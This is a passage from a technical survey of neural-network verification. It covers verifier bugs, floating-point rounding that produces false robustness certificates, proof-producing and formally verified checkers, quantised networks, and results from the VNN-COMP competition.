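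Extremely large weights are easy to spot, although Zombori and colleagues also found ways to disguise them. They proposed defending against this attack by adding random noise of up to one part in a billion to every weight. The noise did not change the classifier's accuracy. It disables the hidden component about half the time and should otherwise expose it. In one altered classifier whose hidden component still worked after the noise, MIPVerify found a violation for 98.3% of the test images.

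### Bugs in the verifier

At the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proving every property in a set about vision transformers, a type of image network. No other tool found a violation, so the result could have been correct. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount in *SoundnessBench* that the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. Competitions usually check tools against each other, which can't expose a false proof when the other tools find no violation.

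Zhou and colleagues therefore made test problems with known answers. They chose a point near a corner of the permitted region around an input and trained a network to misclassify that point but resist attacks everywhere else in the region. Because these goals conflict, each training step also used attacks from up to 300 recent rounds, which kept the network resistant to them.

Most verifiers run a quick attack before they attempt a proof, so a planted violation is useful only if attacks miss it. Zhou and colleagues kept a violation only if neither a standard attack with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each nor a combination of other attacks found it. In two networks they examined more closely, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs the network classified correctly. The final benchmark has 26 small networks with 206 planted violations. It also includes problems without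 planted violations, so developers cannot assume that every property is false.

The table shows how many of the planted violations each tool missed and wrongly reported as "verified", with a limit of 100 seconds per problem:

| Verifier | Planted violations it could be tested on | False proofs | Affected networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 206 | 10 | Average pooling |
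| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 206 | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 206 | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 206 | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 | Tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | – |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the average of each patch. auto_LiRPA calculated bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width, so the bounds were wrong when a network used a different step, and the library gave no warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Because the two tools shared the faulty code, their agreement on a property would not have been independent evidence that it was true. The cause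 of Marabou's errors remains unknown, but its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's engine for quadratic problems.

A zero in the table is only weak evidence that a tool is sound, because a tool that runs out of time cannot return a wrong answer. On the simplest convolutional networks, for example, PyRAT proved 25% of the properties that had no planted violations, while α,β-CROWN proved 45% when splitting on neurons.

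Wrong answers also turn up in the annual competition, although a loss of 150 points against a gain of 10 means that a tool profits on average only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results for thirteen tools. On the main set of benchmarks, eight of them had at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect:

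| Tool | Problems solved | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The last column counts both false answers and violations reported without the required counterexample, so it does not show how many false proofs each tool gave. Agate, an early prototype, received no credit for any violation, which suggests that most of its 955 errors were missing or invalid counterexamples. ACT compares its bounds with sample runs of the network to detect unsound results, yet it still appears in the table. The five tools with no recorded errors include PyRAT and Vibecheck. Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded" (written largely by prompting an AI model), solved 3,108 problems.

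These counts can also miss errors. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. If no tool supplies one, a false "verified" earns full points. Benchmarks with known answers could catch these errors. The competition now includes a version of SoundnessBench and a set of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles, half of them solvable. These networks use components inspired by those in Katz and colleagues' hardness proof. Ladner and colleagues say the organisers will explore using such known answers to judge the results.

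### Rounding in the network that runs

A verifier without bugs, working with exact arithmetic, can still give a false guarantee about the deployed network. Many networks run in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but 2^24 + 1 needs a 25th digit. The standard rule rounds it down to 2^24, so the added 1 disappears:

| Calculation | Single precision | Double precision | Exact |
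|---|---|---|---|
| (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both rows add the same three numbers. In single precision, the order of the additions alone changes the result from 0 to 1.

A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the weights do not determine the order of addition. Even ten numbers can be grouped into a sum in more than 34 million ways, and on parallel hardware the grouping can change from one run to the next. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) compared five ways of computing a convolutional layer in the PyTorch library, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. With the same weights and images, the outputs usually differed slightly after one layer.

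Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact real-number output, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce. Interval tools can achieve theoretical soundness in floating-point arithmetic by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Szász and colleagues prove that this does not guarantee practical soundness, because interval bounds computed with one order of operations may miss outputs that the network produces with another.

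For example, if the verifier subtracts first in the three-number sum, it rounds nothing and gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact answer. If the deployed network adds first, it outputs 0, which is outside that interval. A verifier that also adds first would put 2^24 + 1 between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2 and end with [0, 2], which contains both 0 and 1. If the verifier computes in double precision, however, it gets [1, 1] in either order, so it misses the network's output even when it adds first.

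Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations on networks they had designed to behave normally in one computing environment and produce different outputs in another. Some networks responded to the precision of the arithmetic and others to the order of the additions. All ten configurations failed the precision test and the hardest ordering test but passed the easiest ordering test. In these tests, a verifier can describe the real-number network correctly and still certify a deployed network that misbehaves. MIPVerify's failure in 2021 was different because the solver was wrong even about the real-number network.

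The competition's organisers face the same problem when they decide whether a counterexample is valid. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples whose inputs and outputs satisfied the constraints only within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a property while another reported a counterexample slightly outside the permitted region, and both answers could count as correct.

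Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output with fixed software versions. If the output misses the forbidden region by at most 10^−4, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot count against a tool that reports a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule cannot settle borderline cases for every implementation, because the reference computation also rounds.

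### Do ordinary networks have this problem?

The networks in these attacks contain values chosen to make rounding errors large. In the small network, rounding in the three additions changes y by less than one millionth in single precision. The true maximum of y is 2, so the property y ≤ 2.5 has a margin of 0.5 and also holds for the network as it runs in single precision. The property y ≤ 2 has no margin, so the real-number proof does not establish it for single precision. It still holds there, because the rounding errors are too small to raise y to the next storable number above 2.

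Complete verifiers are the most exposed to this problem, because they can prove properties with almost no margin. Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that they had trained for robustness, without tampering with the weights. They took an image that MIPVerify had certified and dimmed it until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then found a permitted change to the dimmed image that almost altered the network's classification, and added tiny random variations to that change until rounding errors did alter it.

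They tried 32 images from each dataset with all five ways of computing the convolutions, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found an input that changed the class although MIPVerify had certified that none existed. Of these, 66 involved CIFAR-10, and 32 involved the method with the largest rounding errors, a fast algorithm for graphics processors. In 18 of the 82, the class had already changed before any random variation.

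This success rate shows that someone who controls only the input can produce a false certificate for a normally built network. It doesn't measure how often certificates for ordinary images are false, because Jia and Rinard searched for the brightness at which each certificate was weakest.

CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the dimmed versions, while MIPVerify certified them all. Jia and Rinard warn that a safety margin, such as verifying robustness for changes of up to 0.1 but claiming it only up to 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because the rounding error depends on the network and may exceed any margin chosen in advance. They also showed that CROWN gives false proofs if an attacker can choose the network's weights and architecture.

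*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studied how well such margins work in practice. The certifier it used relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. The certifier accepts an image if the correct class leads every other class by more than this limit times the permitted distance. Its calculations are exact, and its developers formally verified the code, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. The limit applies to all inputs, so it usually overestimates the change near a particular image and leaves a large margin.

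Murray first looked for false certificates on three ordinary trained image classifiers running in single precision. He found some for each classifier, but only for distances between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. The standard distances for these classifiers are 0.141 to 0.3, measured as straight-line distance across all pixels. At those distances, he used an attack to search around every certified test image for an image that the classifier would label differently. He found none, although the attack could have missed some.

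The distances at which false certificates appeared depended heavily on the precision of the arithmetic. In half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits, they were about 0.0004 to 0.009, roughly 10,000 times larger than in single precision. In double precision, they were at most 5 × 10^−15. A margin that is large enough in one format may therefore be too small after a developer moves the same network to a less precise one.

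Murray then changed some of the networks' constants so that large intermediate values cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors behind. In the MNIST classifier, this multiplied the rounding errors by about a million but lowered accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard distance, and Murray found real counterexamples for 24 of them. The same approach refuted 204 certificates (2.5% of those issued) for a classifier of clothing images and 370 (7.9%) for a CIFAR-10 classifier. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals, because its calculations leave out rounding errors.

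## How can a proof be made to hold for the network that actually runs?

Independently checkable evidence guards against rounding in the solver and bugs in the verifier. Rounding in the deployed network is a separate problem, which requires either a translation that describes the computer's arithmetic or a bound on how far that arithmetic can differ from exact real arithmetic.

### Certificates made of weighted sums

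A branch-and-bound proof ends with a set of cases, each of which the solver has reported as impossible. The solver can give a list of weights as evidence for each case. By Farkas' lemma, a set of linear equations and inequalities has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them is plainly false, such as 1 ≤ 0. Equations can have any weight, but inequalities need weights of 0 or more. Once the solver has found the weights, checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

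In the small network, take the case in which x1 + x2 is negative or 0, so that h1 is 0. Linear programs have no strict inequalities, so the query asks for y ≥ 2.5:

```
weight 1      2.5 <= y
weight 1      y   =  h1 + h2
weight 1      h1  <= 0
weight 1      h2  <= 0.5*x1 - 0.5*x2 + 1
weight 0.5    x1  <= 1
weight 0.5    -x2 <= 1
-----------------------------------------
sum           2.5 <= 2
```

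All the variables cancel, leaving a false statement, which shows that this case contains no violation. The other two leaves of the search tree have similar certificates. For example, when both ReLUs are active, y = 2·x1 and the constraint x1 ≤ 1 gets weight 2. The tree and its certificates form the proof. A checker confirms that each split covers both states of a ReLU and that the weighted constraints at each leaf add up to a false statement.

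No valid certificate can exist for a property that the network violates, so an exact checker would reject any supposed proof of the false claims that Zombori and colleagues got from MIPVerify.

The fourth line of the certificate comes from the triangle relaxation. It depends on the shape of the ReLU, so no weighted sum of the network's linear equations can produce it, and the proof has to justify it separately. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) presents a version of Marabou that records such steps as lemmas while it builds the tree. Each lemma contains a new bound, the name of the rule Marabou used to derive it, and the weights that prove the earlier bounds it was derived from. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

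The tests used 180 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, and Marabou proved 113 of them. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, of which 77, spread over 16 queries, failed the check. The researchers passed each failed leaf to cvc5, a general SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which proved every one of them impossible in under 20 seconds. Marabou's results were therefore correct despite the errors in some of its proofs. This suggests using a fast verifier for most of the search and a slower, more exact solver for the few leaves that fail.

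Recording the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average. This figure probably leaves out the slowdown from switching off the bound-tightening steps that could not yet produce proofs, which the researchers had done. Marabou also simplified each query before it began recording, so the proofs would not expose a bug in the simplification.

### The size of the proofs

A proof tree grows with the number of splits, and that number can be exponential in the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) found that memory can run out even on small networks. With 16 gigabytes, Marabou failed on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries while recording proofs. The proofs in their comparison contained an average of about 302,000 sets of weights.

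Most of that material was unnecessary, because Marabou stores every lemma as soon as it derives it, before it is clear whether any leaf will depend on it. Isac and colleagues work backwards from each leaf and delete the lemmas that it doesn't depend on. They also use the slack in each contradiction to delete more. For instance, the sum for the small network misses by 0.5, so they could delete a lemma that accounts for only 0.3 of the gap.

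On ACAS Xu, this cut the average proof to about 53,000 sets of weights and the checking time from 66 seconds to 8, but slowed verification from 266 seconds to 288. Across six groups of benchmarks, proofs shrank by 37% to 82%. Deleting unused lemmas, even without using the slack, prevented every memory failure on ACAS Xu, and Marabou then settled 151 of the 180 queries instead of 123. The tests included every competition benchmark that the proof-producing version can reasonably handle, and the largest network had 1,750 ReLUs.

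### Checking the checker

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could make mistakes too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a replacement that uses exact arithmetic. It is written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The researchers also used Imandra to prove that whenever their checker accepts a proof tree, the query at the root has no solution.

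The proof works up the tree from the leaves. At a leaf, it needs only the easy half of Farkas' lemma. Any solution would make every weighted sum of the constraints true, so if one of those sums is false, there is no solution. At a split, any solution to the parent query also solves one of the two child queries, so if neither child has a solution, the parent has none.

Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs in the test, which came from one network with 137 ReLUs and one with 32. Marabou took between 5 and 6 seconds on average to find a proof, and its own checker took 0.03 seconds or less. The verified Imandra checker took about 25 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to Imandra's exact arithmetic and part to storing the data in simple lists. They left out proofs of 5 megabytes or more and switched off Marabou's ReLU lemmas, so the test does not show that the Imandra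 checker could handle proofs for ACAS Xu.

The theorem concerns the constraints at the root of the tree. It does not guarantee that these constraints match the network file, or that the computer running the network follows them exactly.

### Certifiers with verified code

Another approach is to prove once that the verifier's code is correct, so that its answers need no certificates. Complete verifiers are too large and complicated for this, but a certifier based on a Lipschitz constant is much smaller. It multiplies the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices, where a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so the product is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

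In the small network, the first layer and the output layer each have spectral norm √2, so y changes by at most twice the straight-line distance that the input moves. At (0.5, 0), y is 1, so the certifier can certify that y stays at or below 2.5 within a distance of 0.75 of that point.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote such a certifier in Dafny, a language whose tools check a program against its specification. While doing so, they found three exploitable flaws in an earlier certifier:

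- **Small weights.** They took an ordinary MNIST classifier, repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. This left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but a bug made the calculated Lipschitz constant far too small. The certifier reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.
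- **Equal scores.** The certifier declared any output robust at every distance if all its scores were equal. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score 0.
- **Rounding.** With extremely small weights, the calculated Lipschitz constant could round to 0.

The earlier certifier also had a design flaw: it used power iteration, which approaches a spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small and a guarantee that is too strong. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It starts from the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the small network's first layer. Each further step multiplies a matrix by its own transpose and corrects for the multiplication at the end. The bound falls to 1.68, 1.54 and then 1.48, and never drops below the true value of about 1.41.

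The verified certifier uses exact fractions throughout, so it makes no rounding errors itself. But its specification describes a network that computes with real numbers, and Murray found false certificates from this certifier. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points to a related problem in newer designs. One training method uses reduced precision to save time while keeping the Lipschitz constant low, so the constant's validity also depends on the arithmetic used in training.

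In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) aim to cover more of the path from the trained network to the proof. Normally, a developer exports a network from a library such as PyTorch to ONNX, and the verifier converts the file again. Each conversion can change a detail, such as how a layer pads the edges of an image, and the proof would then cover the wrong network. In TorchLean, the user defines the network once, in the proof language Lean. Lean can interpret that definition over the real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals, and it checks certificates from outside verifiers against the same definition. TorchLean marks the code that runs on graphics processors as an explicit assumption, outside the proof.

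### The network as a C program

Software verifiers check ordinary programs for bugs, and many of them model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. A C program also states the number format and the order of operations, which an ONNX file leaves open. The small network becomes:

```
int main() {
  float x1 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
  float x2 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
  __VERIFIER_assume(x1 >= -1.0f && x1 <= 1.0f);
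  __VERIFIER_assume(x2 >= -1.0f && x2 <= 1.0f);
  float y = fmaxf(x1 + x2, 0.0f) + fmaxf(x1 - x2, 0.0f);
  if (y > 2.5f) reach_error();
  return 0;
}
```

The first two lines of the function allow any floating-point inputs, and the next two restrict them to the square. The verifier must show that the program can never call `reach_error`. A proof then holds for the network as it runs, as long as the compiler does not rearrange the arithmetic.

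Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, use the activation x/(1 + |x|) to show the effect of rounding. This function always rises over the real numbers, but in single precision it returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 and about 0.93749994 for the slightly larger input 15.000003. A proof that assumed the function always rises would not hold for the program.

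They gave eight software verifiers 912 tasks with known answers, 450 of them safe and 462 unsafe. The tasks ranged from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task:

| Tool | Correct proofs | Real violations found | False proofs | False alarms | Out of time or memory | Unknown or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
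| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 80 | 340 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 535 | 180 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 540 | 313 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 557 | 318 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 755 | 109 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 894 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 542 | 361 |

On average, the tools answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly. CBMC's errors include some timeouts, which it reports with an error code. Only PeSCo gave false proofs, but a quarter of CBMC's definite answers were false alarms.

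Many of the false alarms involved functions such as the exponential, whose code is not part of the program. A tool that lets an unknown function return any value can report violations that never occur. For the 180 tasks with such functions, Manino and colleagues added C code for them from the MUSL library. CBMC's definite answers fell from 169 to 57 and Pinaka's from 127 to 58, but nearly all the lost answers were wrong. With the added code, CPAChecker and PeSCo answered more tasks, but most of their answers were wrong. ESBMC answered slightly fewer tasks.

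Size was the main obstacle. On average, the tools solved 42% of the tasks about single layers with 2 to 10 values, but less than 10% in each category of whole-network tasks. Of the 296 tasks about controllers from the neural network verification competition, CBMC solved 80 and the other tools solved none. Of the tools that gave no wrong answers, ESBMC was the most successful, but it solved only 16 of 108 tasks on one family of networks, and most of those involved networks with layers just four neurons wide.

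The tools do not improve steadily either. The 2024 version of ESBMC, shown in the table, solved 162 tasks. The 2025 version solved 231 but gave ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version gave no wrong answers but solved only 114.

Manino and colleagues also provide some evidence on how often rounding matters in practice. Neural network verifiers had already found violations for 208 of the tasks taken from the competition. When the researchers ran those counterexamples through the C versions, they reproduced a violation for all but two of the tasks. They checked only violations, so the result does not show how often a real-number proof fails for the C program.

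### Networks with few bits

Phones and microcontrollers often run quantised networks, which store weights and intermediate values as small integers, commonly with 8 bits. Integer addition does not round, so the order of additions does not affect the result unless a sum exceeds the integer range. A quantised network's behaviour is therefore easier to specify exactly than a floating-point network's.

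Binarised networks are the extreme case, with weights and hidden values that are all 1 or −1. A neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold. Each product is 1 when the input and the weight agree and −1 when they differ, so the neuron only has to count agreements. With three inputs a, b and c, weights 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0, the output h is 1 when at least two of "a", "b" and "not c" are true. Six clauses express this exactly:

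- not a, or not b, or h
- not a, or c, or h
- not b, or c, or h
- not h, or a, or b
- not h, or a, or not c
- not h, or b, or not c

Ordinary SAT solvers can process these clauses without arithmetic, and they commonly produce proofs that separate programs can check. For a neuron with hundreds of inputs, the translation adds variables that hold a running count, because listing a clause for every combination would take too many. However, restricting a network to two values per weight usually makes it less accurate.

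Networks with more bits translate into bit-vector formulas, in which each variable is a fixed-length string of bits and addition works as it does in a processor. Suppose that the small network stores its values as signed 8-bit integers in units of 1/64, so that 64 stands for 1. The first neuron becomes:

```
(declare-const X1 (_ BitVec 8))
(declare-const X2 (_ BitVec 8))
(define-fun Z1 () (_ BitVec 8) (bvadd X1 X2))
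(define-fun H1 () (_ BitVec 8) (ite (bvsge Z1 #x00) Z1 #x00))
```

At the input (1, 1), the sum should be 128, but signed 8-bit integers stop at 127. The sum wraps round to −128, the ReLU turns it into 0, and the network outputs 0 instead of 2. Over the real numbers, y is never less than 2·x1, but the 8-bit version violates this property. Implementations usually avoid the problem by adding in a wider format or clamping the sum at 127. The formula has to match the method the device uses.

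Verdicts can also change because the weights are rounded to fit the format, and more bits do not always help. Suppose that the two output weights of the small network were 0.3 instead of 1. The largest output would be 0.6, so the property "y is at most 0.6" would hold. The table shows what happens when only these weights are rounded:

| Binary digits after the point | Stored weight | Largest output | Is y at most 0.6? |
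|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.625 | No |
| 5 | 0.3125 | 0.625 | No |
| 6 | 0.296875 | 0.59375 | Yes |

A proof for one format therefore says little about another, unless the property has a margin larger than the rounding can use up.

Exact verification also becomes harder in some respects. A solver has to break arithmetic down into operations on single bits, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers involves 64 products of bits that must then be added up. ReLU networks are manageable over the real numbers because a solver can treat a fixed pattern of active neurons as a linear program, but rounding and wrapping prevent this.

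The problem can also be harder in theory. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in 2021 that verifying quantised networks against bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers expect this class of problems to be larger than NP. The result relies on formulas that state the number of bits compactly, so a short formula can describe very long numbers. For a fixed format such as 8 bits, verification remains in NP, because running the network on a violating input quickly confirms the violation.

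### Bounds that allow for rounding

Modelling every bit is unnecessary if a verifier can prove that all the rounding errors together are too small to change the answer. In 2026, Murray did this for Lipschitz-based certification. The ordinary check requires the gap between the two highest scores to exceed L·δ, where L is the gap's Lipschitz constant and δ is the permitted distance. A larger L cannot account for rounding, because rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's check therefore adds two separate error terms:

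gap computed at x > L·δ + E(x) + E(δ).

E(x) bounds the rounding error in the gap at the original input x, and E(δ) bounds it at every input within distance δ of x. The argument goes from the computed gap at x to the exact gap at x, then to the exact gap at a nearby input, and finally to the computed gap at that nearby input. Only the second step uses the Lipschitz constant.

The certifier calculates the error terms layer by layer. A layer can multiply the error it receives by up to roughly its spectral norm, and it adds rounding errors in proportion to the size of the values. For a sum of n products, the rounding error is at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny allowance for numbers near 0. In single precision, u is 2^−24, so the factor for 1,000 products is about 0.00006.

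This limit holds for any order of addition, which removes one of the main obstacles to a guarantee about deployed networks. But the method makes other assumptions:

- The hardware rounds each operation to the nearest number. The main version also assumes that it keeps extremely small numbers instead of replacing them with 0.
- No value overflows, which the certifier checks.
- The activation function introduces no rounding, which is true of ReLU but not of sigmoid or tanh.
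- Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the products. Fast convolution algorithms that multiply different quantities need their own analysis.

The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray's certifier could prove robust for networks running in single precision:

| Test set | Assuming real arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
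| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

For the last column, the certifier also runs the network in double precision and measures how far the single-precision values differ from the double-precision ones. This measurement replaces part of the worst-case estimate and can be done before the network is deployed. The certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found earlier, including those for networks with altered constants.

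The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the inputs are much larger relative to the distance being certified, and the error terms grow with the inputs. Network size does not explain it, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and lost only about one percentage point. In half precision, where u is 2^−11, the certifier could not prove anything for any of the networks.

Murray also replaced most of the exact fractions in the Gram iteration with double-precision arithmetic and a proven limit on its error. For the CIFAR-10 network, this cut the one-off calculation from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds, after which each input takes a few milliseconds. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, except for the extension to hardware that replaces tiny numbers with 0 and some standard facts about matrices, which the proof assumes. The Rocq proof covers only one order of addition,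 although the textbook limit it builds on holds for any order. The certifier is a Python program that has not been proved correct.

A mixed-integer program can allow for rounding in a similar way, by giving each operation an error variable. In the small network, the first neuron's input becomes z1 = x1 + x2 + e1, where e1 lies between −2^−23 and 2^−23. With similar variables for the other two additions, the largest possible y rises from 2 to about 2.0000004, which still proves y ≤ 2.5. The encoding becomes an over-approximation because the variables allow any rounding within those limits.

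However, Gurobi's default tolerance of 10^−6 is larger than these error variables, so its answer is not reliable to that precision. Neumaier and Shcherbina described a remedy in 2004 that uses the same principle as a Farkas certificate. Any weights of the right signs give a valid upper bound on y, even if the solver found them with rounding errors. A tool can therefore take the solver's weights and recalculate the bound itself, rounding upwards at every step. It must do this for every case that the search closes and check that the cases together cover all the inputs.

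## How large are the networks that can be verified today?

The largest network in the field's annual competition has 138 million parameters (weights and biases). The winning tool settled every problem about it in both 2025 and 2026. But the same tool left more than a third of the problems undecided for two image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of what tools can verify.

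### The tools and how they work

In the competition, a benchmark is a set of related problems whose time limits can total at most six hours. Teams choose among three cloud machines that cost the same: one with 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics card, and two with fewer cores and a graphics card, which has 16 gigabytes of memory on one machine and 24 on the other. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools used the machine with the 24-gigabyte card.

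A benchmark counts towards the main ranking if at least half of the participants vote for it. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion. The main ranking had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the highest possible scores were 1,600 and 2,400. A second ranking covered nine other benchmarks in 2025 and six in 2026.

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 | Main method | Solver inside |
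|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,567 | 2,344 | Linear bounds, splitting | Mixed-integer, for smaller networks |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,279 | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, splitting | Mixed-integer |
| PyRAT | 1,228 | 1,814 | Zonotopes, splitting | – |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430 | 1,726 | SMT-style search with linear bounds | Linear |
| NNV | 796 | 1,150 | Star sets | Linear |
| CORA | 987 | 1,056 | Zonotopes, splitting | – |
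| Bright | – | 1,001 | Linear bounds, splitting | Mixed-integer, for some cases |
| n2v | – | 985 | Star sets | Linear |
| SuperSimple | – | 665 | Linear bounds, no splitting | – |
| ACT | – | 650 | Abstract domains, splitting | Mixed-integer or linear, optional |
| nnenum | 740 | 489 | Star sets | Linear |
| SobolBox | 593 | 451 | Sampling, no real proofs | SMT, for reading and checking properties |
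| Agate | – | 0 | Intervals, splitting | – |

Ladner and colleagues conclude, as Kaulen and colleagues did a year earlier, that the best tools use graphics processors to compute linear bounds and combine these with branch and bound. Some tools still use mixed-integer programming as a component. On smaller networks, for example, α,β-CROWN first tightens each neuron's l and u using bounds it computes itself, then gives the encoding to Gurobi. NeuralSAT keeps the search strategy and learned clauses of SMT solving. No entrant relied on semidefinite programs or hybrid automata.

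Vibecheck finished within 3% of the winner in its first year. Its two developers, one of whom had created nnenum, built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### Results by benchmark

The table shows the share of problems that α,β-CROWN solved, either with a proof or a counterexample. Some of the problems differed between the two years.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | 2025 | 2026 |
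|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 100% | 100% |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99% | 99% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Traffic signs, binarised | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 95.6% | 80% |
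| Power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 91.3% | 98.6% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 100% | 100% |

The 18 VGG16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel. Each neuron in the first layer reads a 3-by-3 patch of pixels, so changing one pixel affects at most nine of the layer's 50,176 positions and leaves most of the network's early values fixed. The benchmark description does not specify how large the changes are when every pixel changes, so the perfect score does not show that VGG16 is robust to changes of the size researchers use for small classifiers.

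The largest lattice networks have only two inputs, and most of their weights are 0. In the MetaRoom problems, the verifier checks whether a classifier still recognises an object after the camera moves about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns about 0.00025 degrees.

A tool also counts as solving a problem when it finds a counterexample to the property. α,β-CROWN did this for 1,182 of the 3,164 problems it solved in the main ranking of 2026. In both years, tools solved traffic-sign problems only by finding counterexamples.

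### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of unstable neurons matters more than the total number of neurons, as Tjeng and colleagues found. One competition benchmark turns this into a test. Its designers' tool, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. To see how this is possible, take a neuron whose input z always lies between 1 and 3, so that it simply outputs z. The expression

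ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable, and at z = 2 the triangle relaxation lets it reach 2.5. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks in 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems, while n2v solved 33.

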